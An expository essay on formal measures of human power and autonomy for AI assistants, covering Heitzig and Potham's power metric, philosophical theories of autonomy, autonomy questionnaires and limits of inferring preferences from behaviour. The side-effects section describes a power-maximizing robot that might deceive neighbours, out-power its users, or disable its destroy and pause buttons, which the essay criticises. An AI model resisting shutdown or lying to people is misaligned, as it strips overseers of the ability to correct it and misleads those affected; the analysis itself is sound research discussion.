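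The axioms for *I* determine more of its form. Under the first four, the labels on goals don't matter, more capability means more power, goals that a person is equally capable of reaching in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and unreachable goals add nothing. These imply that *I* depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Under the fifth, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so the terms must grow faster than *C* does. Under the sixth, discounting every capability equally never changes which of two situations offers more power, which leaves only terms of the form *C*^ζ. Under the seventh, a person's power in two unconnected games is the sum of her power in each, which requires the logarithm. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham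 had called their choice of the logarithm somewhat arbitrary.

The axioms don't specify a value for ζ, and changing it can reverse a ranking. For example, the ranking of two certain goals against five goals that each have a 60% chance depends on ζ. If ζ is 2, the sums are 2 and 1.8, so the two certain goals offer more power. If ζ is 1.5, the sums are 2 and 2.32, so the five uncertain goals offer more.

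Heitzig and Potham favour setting ζ to 2 because it puts full control and pure chance equally far from zero. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens has log₂ *k* bits of power. If the outcome is pure chance, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ *k* bits, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ is 2. This symmetry is no reason to think that people should trade reliability against variety at that rate.

### Four goals or five?

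Suppose the nurse can be sure of reaching any of four goals: staying on her ward, teaching, working in a clinic, or retiring. The table shows her power, calculated with ζ = 2 and no discounting, and what happens to it when someone rewrites the list of goals.

| Goals on the list | Sum of *C*² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four certain goals | 4 | 2 |
| Eight goals, each with a probability of one half | 2 | 1 |
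| The four goals, with "teach" split into "teach mornings" and "teach afternoons", and she can choose either | 5 | 2.32 |
| The same split, but the college assigns mornings or afternoons by coin toss | 3.5 | 1.81 |

The measure works as intended in the second row, where eight coin tosses give her less control than four certainties. In the third row she gains about a third of a bit, although nothing in her life has changed, because the list now includes a choice she always had between mornings and afternoons. In the fourth row she loses power, again with no change in her life, because the list now includes something she never controlled.

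Heitzig and Potham place only one condition on the list of goals, which they call coverage. Every state of the world must belong to at least one goal. The split meets this condition, because every state in which she teaches still belongs to one of the two new goals. Strictly speaking, the second row doesn't meet it, because her present situation belongs to none of the eight goals. Adding a ninth goal for that situation, which counts as attained, gives a sum of 3, or 1.58 bits. The 2025 paper suggests a stricter condition, that each possible course of events fulfil exactly one goal, but one can split a goal without breaking that condition either.

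Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that a list could distort the measure, by accident or through manipulation, if it divides some goals into many more variants than others. Their alternative is to drop the separate list and treat every state in the world model as a goal. This prevents anyone from padding the list, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the world. A model that records whether she teaches in the mornings will assign her a higher power score than one that doesn't.

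The result also depends on how many steps the model includes. If every state counts as a goal, the present state and four outcomes the person can reach with certainty make five goals, or 2.32 bits. Adding a halfway state on the route to each outcome makes nine goals, or 3.17 bits. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single-state goals partly because they behave badly when someone refines the world model. This is the problem of individuating options again, except that a trained model may divide up the world in a way nobody chose.

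The measure also treats all goals on the list equally. When every goal is certain, it ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, so becoming a teacher counts the same as standing in a particular corner of the kitchen. A goal also counts as fully attained once it holds, even if it won't last. If the nurse is about to lose her job on the ward, "work on the ward" still has a capability of 1 today. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the idea of a goal to whole courses of events, such as never entering a certain room, so the list could include keeping a job.

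### From one person to everyone

To avoid helping one person at the expense of others, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power into a single figure:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, as in the 2025 paper, and two people each have 1 bit of power, which is one free choice between two things. The sum is ½ + ½ and *P* is 0. If the robot takes away the first person's choice and raises the second person to 10 bits, the sum is slightly over 1 and *P* is slightly below 0. No gain in the second person's power can make up for the first person's loss. If ξ is 2, even gains to three other people who start with 1 bit each can't make up for it.

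Heitzig and Potham build this aversion to inequality into their axioms. They admit that it may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Many people would agree that nobody should lose their last choice for someone else's convenience, but that is a view about justice and doesn't follow from the structure of the world.

Adding a third person with 1 bit also lowers *P* from 0 to −0.58, even though nobody has lost anything, because *P* measures total disempowerment. This does no harm when the group of people is fixed, but a system that planned across generations would need some other way to compare populations of different sizes. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings.

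Two further steps combine *P* over time and over uncertain futures. For one possible future, *T* = −log₂ Σ *γ*ᵘ 2^(−η*P*ᵤ), where *P*ᵤ is the value of *P* after *u* steps and *γ* is now the robot's own discount factor. Long-term power is then *L* = −log₂ of the average of 2^(−ρ*T*) over the possible futures. At each step, the axioms allow formulas that are unaffected by unevenness, reward it or penalise it. Heitzig and Potham penalise it in both steps so that the robot will avoid large swings in people's power and reduce uncertainty about it. They give mostly pragmatic reasons for combining people first and time second.

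The robot favours actions that lead to higher *L*, but it doesn't always choose the one that leads to the highest *L*. Heitzig and Potham want this because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

### How well do people pursue their goals?

Unlike empowerment, this measure allows for human mistakes. Suppose the robot can offer someone a menu of *k* options, each of which fulfils a different goal. She picks the right one with probability *e*^β/(*e*^β + *k* − 1), where β is a rationality parameter. Her power is highest when *k* is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

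If β is 2 and ζ is 2, the highest-scoring menu has six options, and she gets what she wants about 60% of the time. With two options she would get it 88% of the time, but that menu scores only 0.63 bits, compared with 1.09 for six options. If β is 3 instead, the highest-scoring menu has 19 options. A robot that underestimated her β would offer her a much shorter menu and calculate that this increased her power.

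It seems right that a menu of 10,000 options doesn't give people 10,000 usable choices. But the measure now depends on a judgement about how competent people are, which can easily be wrong or condescending. The 60% figure also depends on ζ. If ζ were 3, the best menu for the same person would have about three options.

### The robot and the locked door

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the measure in a small gridworld. A simulated human wanted to reach a green square but could not get past a locked door. The robot didn't know this goal, so it treated every open cell as somewhere the human might want to go. It learned by trial and error to increase the human's long-term power, with ζ at 2 and ξ at 1. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

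Moving aside matters because a robot standing in the doorway would leave the human as stuck as before. The experiment shows that a system can learn several helpful steps in a row without guessing what anyone wants. But it doesn't test the most disputable choices. The grid had already divided the world into cells that counted equally, there was only one human, and opening the door would increase the human's options under almost any way of counting them.

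### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that increases *L* to sometimes ask people to confirm an order, because people make mistakes and an irreversible action ends their chance to choose differently. In one of their models, where people err 10% of the time, the robot asks once and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to make binding promises about its own behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

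Heitzig and Potham also expect less welcome behaviour. The robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might give someone the means to harm themselves if its model predicted that they probably wouldn't. It might also lead people to hold false beliefs about one another. Suppose some neighbours would each help repair a shared well only if they expected the others to help, and each correctly expects that nobody will. By falsely telling each of them that the rest have agreed, the robot could get the well repaired and leave everyone with more options. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot's model predicts. Someone would then have to judge how much honesty is worth in bits.

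The robot might also resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which the robot can disable. A working button gives people an extra option, but they lose the robot's help if they use it. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. In one numerical example, people have 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press it less than about one time in eleven, so it disables the button when they are more likely than that to want a pause.

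Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as *L* measures it. That defence works only if the measure and the world model are right. People would have most reason to pause the robot if it was wrong about their power, for example because its list of goals left out something they cared about. If the robot disables the button then, its designers' judgements become much harder to correct. Heitzig and Potham do call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

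### Is structure easier to learn than value?

The main argument for measuring people's power without considering what they want is that a system can learn the structure of the world more reliably than it can learn what people value. People's goals change, and their behaviour is often consistent with several different goals. By contrast, a robot can test whether a key opens a door without knowing why anyone would want to go through it. Mistakes about goals may also do more damage. An assistant that wrongly concludes that a nurse wants to teach might help her give up her hospital job, whereas one that ignores her wishes and measures only her options has a reason to keep both jobs open to her.

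This is convincing for keys and doors, but two of the inputs are not purely structural. One is the list of goals, which Heitzig and Potham hope to derive from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. This has the advantage of requiring no data about the nurse herself. But which goals people write about depends on what they value, so the list might leave out a goal that hardly anyone has described. They also mention replacing equal weights with learned beliefs about each person's actual goals, which would make the robot more useful but bring back the problem the approach was meant to avoid.

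The other input is the model of how people act. Heitzig and Potham say that parts of it, including people's habits and their expectations of one another, are "semantically loaded", meaning that they can't be determined from the structure of the world. To learn how people behave when they want something, a system needs examples in which someone knows what they wanted. It must therefore still infer preferences from imperfectly rational behaviour, though now for people in general. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in this model could be convenient for the system. A robot that assumed everybody reads the instructions would overestimate people's power.

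If the model predicts that people have a 70% chance of reaching a goal, researchers can test this by asking a hundred people to try and counting how many succeed. There is no equally direct test for a label that says a conversation respected someone's autonomy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose something similar to monitor systems already in use, based on how often users reach the goal they are pursuing and how many goals they would satisfy by accident. To calculate the first figure, someone has to record what each user was trying to do.

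## What a tracker of autonomy would have to capture

Even a perfect record of what people were trying to do wouldn't show whether their goals were their own. Foster describes three ways of interfering with a choice: removing options beforehand, changing what the person wants, and choosing on her behalf. In his example, a graduate named Jill could become a teacher through any of these, or by choosing freely. A count of her options reliably detects only the first kind of interference.

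### Five people and three readings

Suppose the company hopes to get by with three readings. It counts each person's options, asks how satisfied she is, and asks whether she stands by what she is doing. It tries them on five people:

- A servant has spent his life in one household and has stopped wanting anything he can't have there.
- A patient agrees to an operation because her surgeon told her, wrongly, that no drug would help.
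- An addict takes a drug and hates the craving that makes him take it.
- Another patient asks a doctor she has good reason to trust to choose between two drugs for her.
- A woman gives her savings to a movement because its leader, a hypnotist, has implanted a devotion to it.

| Person | Options | Satisfaction | Stands by it? | What the readings miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented servant | Few | High | Yes | Whether he would want more if he could have it |
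| Misinformed patient | Several | High | Yes | That she believes something false |
| Unwilling addict | Several | Low | No | Whether he is able to resist |
| Deferring patient | Several | High | Yes | That her trust is well founded and she can withdraw it |
| Hypnotised devotee | Several | High | Yes | Where her devotion came from |

The misinformed patient, the deferring patient and the devotee have identical readings, but only the deferring patient is clearly autonomous. A model given only these readings would have to score all three the same, however many labelled examples it was trained on, so telling them apart requires different inputs.

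The count of options does give the servant a low score, but it would give the same score to a nun who gave up the same things after years of thought. The philosopher Jon Elster calls what happened to the servant adaptive preference formation, and illustrates it with the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. On Elster's account, the process is unconscious and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't reach, which distinguishes it from learning something new about the grapes.

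The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* collects harder cases. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful but part of a woman's lot. Thomas Hill imagines a Deferential Wife, who moves to a new city for her husband's career, treats her own friendships as unimportant and rarely forms interests of her own. Philosophers disagree about whether such women lack autonomy. Marilyn Friedman thinks a woman who stays with an abusive husband for religious reasons may be acting on what she cares about most, but is less autonomous than a woman who rejects the norms that keep her there. Anyone who labels conversations for a tracker will have to take a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

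The company would make the opposite mistake if its score fell whenever an assistant told someone what to do, because the same rule would penalise good doctors. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, holds that even submission can be autonomous if the person competently authorised it at the start or continues to do so. Evidence that the deferring patient gave this authorisation may come from weeks before or after the conversation.

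### Wanting to want

Asking people whether they stand by what they are doing worked well for the addict, and the best-known theory of autonomy builds on this. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires to do things from second-order desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand her patients, without wanting to act on it. If she wanted the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

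Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt says he makes that desire more truly his own by siding with it, so he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. A willing addict is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

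Frankfurt was writing about free will, and other philosophers adopted his theory as an account of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin proposed a very similar account, on which autonomous people identify with their desires when they reflect on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later replaced this requirement with others, including that people be able to ask whether they identify with a desire.

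One reason for the change was that "identify" is ambiguous, which also makes it hard to write a survey question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, identifying with a desire can mean acknowledging it as part of oneself or approving of it. A man with a bad temper may acknowledge that it is part of him while wishing it weren't. Addicts can acknowledge their cravings, so acknowledging a desire doesn't show that someone is autonomous. But if autonomy requires approval, people can't be autonomous with respect to any trait they consider a fault.

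The hierarchical theory also does nothing for the misinformed patient, who may approve of all her desires and be wrong only about the drugs.

### What makes the endorsement one's own?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are themselves just desires, so including them in a conflict adds competing desires without settling which are the person's own. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire to settle the matter raises the same question about that desire.

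Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but thought a person could end it by committing himself decisively. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson replies that this is arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. It is like the company declaring its first panel of ethicists final.

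Other critics, including Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman, add that manipulation and oppression can shape people's reflections as easily as their first-order desires. So even if second-order desires did have authority, someone else could have instilled them.

Watson's own solution replaces higher-order desires with values, which are the principles and aims that a person would defend in a cool and honest moment as part of a good life. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that she has no reason to stay married. On Watson's view, she wants to avoid divorce but doesn't value avoiding it. He thinks people usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on, so they don't have to appeal to ever-higher orders of desire. A person also can't reject all her values at once, because she would have no standpoint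 left from which to reject them.

Philosophers still argue about whether this ends the regress. Sarah Buss thinks all theories based on endorsement face a vicious regress, and *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's theory against her. But even if Watson's theory ends the regress, a hypnotist can implant values instead of desires. The devotee would then defend her movement calmly and sincerely as part of a good life.

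#### Wholeheartedness

Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* recounts that Frankfurt later conceded his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He came to rely on wholeheartedness and on being satisfied with one's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Because it isn't a further desire, nobody has to ask what endorses it.

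But it doesn't help with implanted values. A skilled hypnotist would leave his victim without restlessness, so she would count as autonomous. Frankfurt seems willing to accept something like this. In his 1971 paper, he imagines that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and says that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a separate switch for the same light at the same moment.

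That is a defensible view of responsibility, but the company couldn't build a safeguard on it, because an assistant that made its users wholeheartedly devoted to itself would earn a perfect score.

#### How the desire arose

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, judges whether a desire is autonomous by how it developed. On his test, as quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire is autonomous only if the person didn't resist its development when paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. In a later version, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she came to have it, meaning she would judge it negatively or react to it with a negative emotion.

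Suppose someone tells the devotee what the hypnotist did. If she is horrified, her devotion fails the test, which makes this the first of these theories to classify her case correctly. The result depends on her own reaction, so nobody else has to rule on which values are good. The test also distinguishes her from a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove a craving, since the smoker would be pleased to hear that it worked. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

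But the hypnotist might also implant gratitude for having been hypnotised. Christman raises this problem against rival theories. He says that manipulators could shape an entire life so that it all fits together, and that conditioning could be strong enough to survive the discovery of its source. He therefore adds conditions on the person's reflection, for instance that nothing distorts it. If the implanted gratitude distorts the devotee's reflection, the devotee fails the test.

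Somebody then has to explain why the hypnotist distorts her reflection but a loving parent or a good teacher, who also shaped how she thinks, does not. This turns the regress into a question about which influences are acceptable. People can argue about particular influences, such as lying or threats, more easily than about what makes a desire one's own, but deciding which influences are acceptable is still a value judgement.

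Paul Benson objects that the test misses ordinary influences. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched it happen.

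The test is also hard to carry out. The contented servant may never have thought about why he wants so little. To find out how he would react, a researcher has to raise the matter with him. That conversation may change what he wants, so the researcher may be influencing him as well as measuring his autonomy.

#### Other people

Relational accounts emphasise a person's dealings with others. Most philosophers would accept that parents, friends and teachers help people to become autonomous. Some go further and hold that relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is.

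Andrea Westlund's version requires a disposition to answer for one's commitments when other people challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts as autonomous only the one who is prepared to listen and respond to critics, even if they never persuade her. The Deferential Wife would almost certainly fail, because any answers she gave would be her husband's. The devotee fails if the hypnosis has made her unresponsive to criticism, but passes if she can hold a real argument about her movement. A tracker could at least look for this disposition in a conversation, though a clever hypnotist could leave the devotee's ability to argue intact.

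Benson's account adds a sense of one's own worth to the conditions for autonomy. In his example, a doctor treats his excitable, imaginative wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical establishment, so she comes to doubt her own judgement. Her reasoning is as good as ever, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. The devotee, who may be full of confidence, would meet this condition.

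Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power over the main affairs of one's life. A medieval serf lacks this power however content he is, and so does the servant if the household decides everything for him. The devotee would lack it if the hypnotist still runs her life, but if he implanted the devotion and then left, she could have as much of it as anyone.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, thinks it is dangerous to define autonomy as requiring good social conditions. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not overriding people's decisions, so if oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, those who most need that protection lose it. Khader cites Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they live on income from a shrine, and that income depends on their visible purity. An outsider who closed the shrine to free them would leave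 them poorer.

A tracker could do the same harm. If poverty and dependence lowered a user's score, an assistant might treat the low score as a reason to steer her. The company could reduce this risk by reporting a person's circumstances separately from her ability to decide. It should also distinguish autonomy as an ideal, which few people reach, from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls basic autonomy, which most adults have and which entitles them to make their own mistakes. A person shouldn't lose control of her decisions because she falls short of the ideal.

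### Two different regresses

Watson's regress is about specifying autonomy, so ending it would still leave the company with the regress of validation. Even if every philosopher accepted Christman's test, the company would still have to find out how the devotee would react to her own history. Conversely, even if a scanner could detect everyone's second-order desires without error, philosophers could still dispute whether those desires make anyone autonomous.

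The two problems combine when the company uses people's own reports as its reference standard. An influence that undermines someone's autonomy can also change what she says about her autonomy, whereas heating a pan of water doesn't change what the marks on the thermometer mean. The devotee would label her sessions with the hypnotist as respectful, and a model fitted to such labels would learn to rate hypnotists highly.

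The company can partly protect its standard by collecting reports that the assistant hasn't influenced. It could ask the nurse, before her first conversation, how she wants to go about her decision. It could also compare users with similar people who never had access to the assistant. If the two groups come to want different things, the assistant has probably changed some users' minds, but somebody would still have to judge whether it taught or manipulated them.

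### Asking people how autonomous they feel

Psychologists have measured autonomy with questionnaires for decades, mostly within Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. The theory treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Deci and Ryan understand autonomy as acting willingly, with a sense of endorsing what one does, and they distinguish this from independence. On some of their scales, people answer direct questions, such as whether they feel free to decide how to live.

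The Relative Autonomy Index, which Ryan and James Connell introduced in 1989, asks about reasons instead. In the original version, schoolchildren rated how true various reasons were for doing things such as homework. External reasons include avoiding trouble. Introjected reasons involve pressure from inside, such as feeling bad about oneself otherwise. Identified reasons refer to something the child considers important, such as understanding the subject, and intrinsic reasons to enjoyment. The index combines the four ratings:

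Index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Ryan and Connell validated their questionnaire partly by checking whether the four kinds of reason form a scale from controlled to autonomous. If they do, ratings of neighbouring kinds should correlate more strongly than ratings of distant ones, and on the whole they did. Children who gave more autonomous reasons also tended to enjoy school more and cope better with setbacks. These results are good evidence that the questions measure a real difference in how children experience their motives, but not evidence about where those motives came from.

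The index gives sensible results for some of the hard cases. The deferring patient would score well if she considered it important to follow good advice. The student who worries about her looks would lose points, because acting to avoid feeling bad about oneself is an introjected reason. On a scale from 1 to 4, she might rate her reasons 2 for enjoyment, 2 for importance, 4 for feeling bad otherwise and 1 for outside pressure. Her score would then be 0 on an index that runs from −9 to 9.

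The contented servant would score much higher. If he gave 3 for enjoyment, 4 for importance and 1 for each kind of pressure, his score would be 7. Suppose he then came to see his position as unjust but couldn't leave, and his ratings changed to 1, 1, 2 and 4. His score would fall to −7, although many people would say he had just begun to think for himself. The index detects an adaptive preference only while the person still feels pressured. Deci and Ryan could reply that the index measures what they mean by autonomy, and that people seldom become fully comfortable with norms that frustrate their needs. That may be true of many people, but the Deferential Wife and the servant are worrying because they are comfortable.

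The weights are also open to dispute. Someone who gives all four kinds of reason the top rating scores 0, and so does someone who gives them all the lowest. So a nurse who loves her work, believes in it, would feel guilty about leaving and badly needs the wages gets the same score as a colleague with hardly any reason to be there.

### What the tracker needs

The cases and theories suggest that a tracker of autonomy would need to capture six things. The table applies them to the nurse deciding whether to leave her ward to teach.

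| Requirement | Question about the nurse | What a transcript can show | What a survey can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Does she know the facts that matter to her decision? | False or one-sided statements by the assistant, but not what she has read elsewhere | What she believes, if it tests her knowledge |
| Options | Could she really take either job, or neither? | The options that came up | The options she knows about |
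| Competence | Can she weigh the options, and does she trust her own judgement? | Signs of confusion, panic or self-doubt | Her confidence, and some of her reasoning |
| History | How did she come to want this? | Influence within the conversation | What she remembers and is willing to say |
| Response to reasons | Would she decide differently if the facts were different? | Whether she changed her mind when new facts came up | Her predictions about herself |
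| Her own view | Does she stand by the decision and the way she reached it? | Only what she happens to say | Her answer, which the assistant may have influenced |

An average of the six items would be misleading. If the misinformed patient scored 0 for information and 10 out of 10 for the other five, she would average 8.3, even though a single false statement decided her choice. A tracker should probably report the items separately and flag any very low score.

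Transcripts are most useful for catching what the assistant did wrong, such as lying or leaving out an obvious alternative. They are poor evidence of the nurse's real options and her history, because the company would need to know about her life outside the conversation. It could study how people respond to reasons by experiment. Volunteers could discuss an imaginary career decision with an assistant that was randomly assigned to argue for one of two jobs, using arguments of equal quality. If nearly all of them ended up preferring the job the assistant had favoured, their preferences would depend more on the assistant than on the merits of the jobs. The company would learn this about its users as a group, but not whether the nurse was an exception.

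## Inferring value from choices and ratings

People who couldn't define a good route to work still choose one every morning. If their choices reflect a standard that nobody can write down, a system might learn the standard from those choices. The company with the AI assistant could then study what its users do and wouldn't need a panel to decide what is good for them.

### Learning goals from behaviour

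In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The system then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what someone did and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone maximizing it would behave, compares that behavior with the record, and adjusts the function.

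Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application of these methods that they know of. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and learned from them how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without having to decide how much each was worth. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

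The algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Researchers often use the formula that reward models apply to labellers' choices, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always.

Even if people are perfectly rational, their behaviour doesn't determine a single reward function. Suppose we add a bonus of 5 for joining a motorway and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. Every trip that joins and then leaves the motorway has the same total reward as before, so drivers behave the same way. But the change would matter for a trip that ended at a motorway service station, because the driver would keep the bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a whole family of reward functions always fits the same behaviour, and describes the conventions that economists and computer scientists use to pick one. This ambiguity is fairly mild,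 because the same observed routes are best under all the functions in the family.

### Scrolling at midnight

The ambiguity is much worse when people may be irrational. Nadia scrolls through her phone at midnight on 88% of nights, although she has to get up at six. She might enjoy it enough to accept being tired, be unable to stop, or underestimate how bad she will feel the next day.

Suppose her chance of scrolling is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *p* − *fc* + *k*. Here *p* is how much more pleasant scrolling is than sleeping, *c* is how much worse off it leaves her tomorrow, and *f* is the fraction of *c* she foresees. The term *k* is a pull that makes her more likely to scroll without making scrolling better for her. Her actual gain from scrolling is *p* − *c*.

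| Explanation | *p* | *c* | *f* | *k* | *x* | Chance she scrolls | What she gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Compulsion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 88% | −2 |
| Mistake about tomorrow | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 88% | −2 |

Ten years of records of what she does at midnight would fit every row equally well. But an assistant trying to help her should leave her alone in the first case, offer to lock the phone in the second, and tell her about tomorrow in the third.

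In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns her goals into actions, including all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. If we assume nothing about Nadia's planner, her behaviour is compatible with her wanting anything.

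If a system acts on its guess, then whatever it does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

#### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation could be:

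- Nadia wants nothing and just follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- She wants to do anything except what she does, and she always fails.

Any explanation of her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations adds only a line or so to that description. And whatever the sensible explanation is, we can reverse both her goals and her planner to get another of about the same length, in which she wants to be exhausted and plans badly.

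These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, can be written briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it would have to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

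*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either, but two accounts of someone's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still differ in a way that matters. For example, someone who believed that Nadia wanted to be exhausted would predict her evenings perfectly, but would also wake her at three in the morning, thinking this would give her what she wanted.

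Examining a person's reasoning, as well as her choices, might help us infer what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has a better hand. If we could read her reasoning, we could tell which. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and those parts aren't labelled.

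### The assumption that separates the three

We can learn more about Nadia by changing her situation. Suppose we give her an accurate account of how she will feel tomorrow, which raises *f* to 1. On another day, we give her the same account at six in the evening and offer to lock her phone from eleven. The phone has no pull on her at six, so *k* is 0. The table shows how likely she is to scroll at midnight or, in the last column, to refuse the lock.

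| Explanation | Ordinary midnight | Midnight, told about tomorrow | Six o'clock, told about tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Compulsion | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Mistake about tomorrow | 88% | 12% | 12% |

The three explanations now make different predictions. But if Nadia behaves as in the compulsion row, someone could reply that she thoroughly enjoys scrolling (*p* = 5 and *c* = 3, as in the enjoyment row) and that the distortion comes at six o'clock, when she hears her mother's voice saying that phones are a waste of time. The voice adds a push of −4 towards the lock. This account also predicts 88%, 88% and 12%.

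To choose between the two accounts, we have to assume that Nadia wants what she chooses at six, when she knows what tomorrow will be like, and that scrolling at midnight is a failure to act on it. The assumption is normative because it changes no prediction about her, only which of her choices an assistant should help her carry out. Watson made a similar assumption when he identified a person's values with what she would defend in a cool and honest moment. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

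*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are. Asking Nadia can rule out one of the worlds if her answer is reliable. But if she says at six that she hates scrolling, she may again be expressing her mother's view, so we need the same assumption to call her answer reliable.

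### Models of limited rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be anything. More recently, researchers have studied how much we can learn from behaviour if we assume that people are irrational in one particular way.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who care disproportionately about the near future. In its example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a value of 30. The person divides each value by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she signs up. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A resolute person would exercise anyway, and a sophisticated one would foresee that she wouldn't exercise and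 so never join.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for people like this, we generally can't infer what they would do if they weighed the future consistently, even from unlimited data on their behaviour. An assistant that thought Nadia's impatience was a bias would want to know exactly that about her. They also note that when someone's preferences change over time, it is unclear what "better" means. For Nadia, it could mean better by the preferences she had when she signed up or by those she had when she went home.

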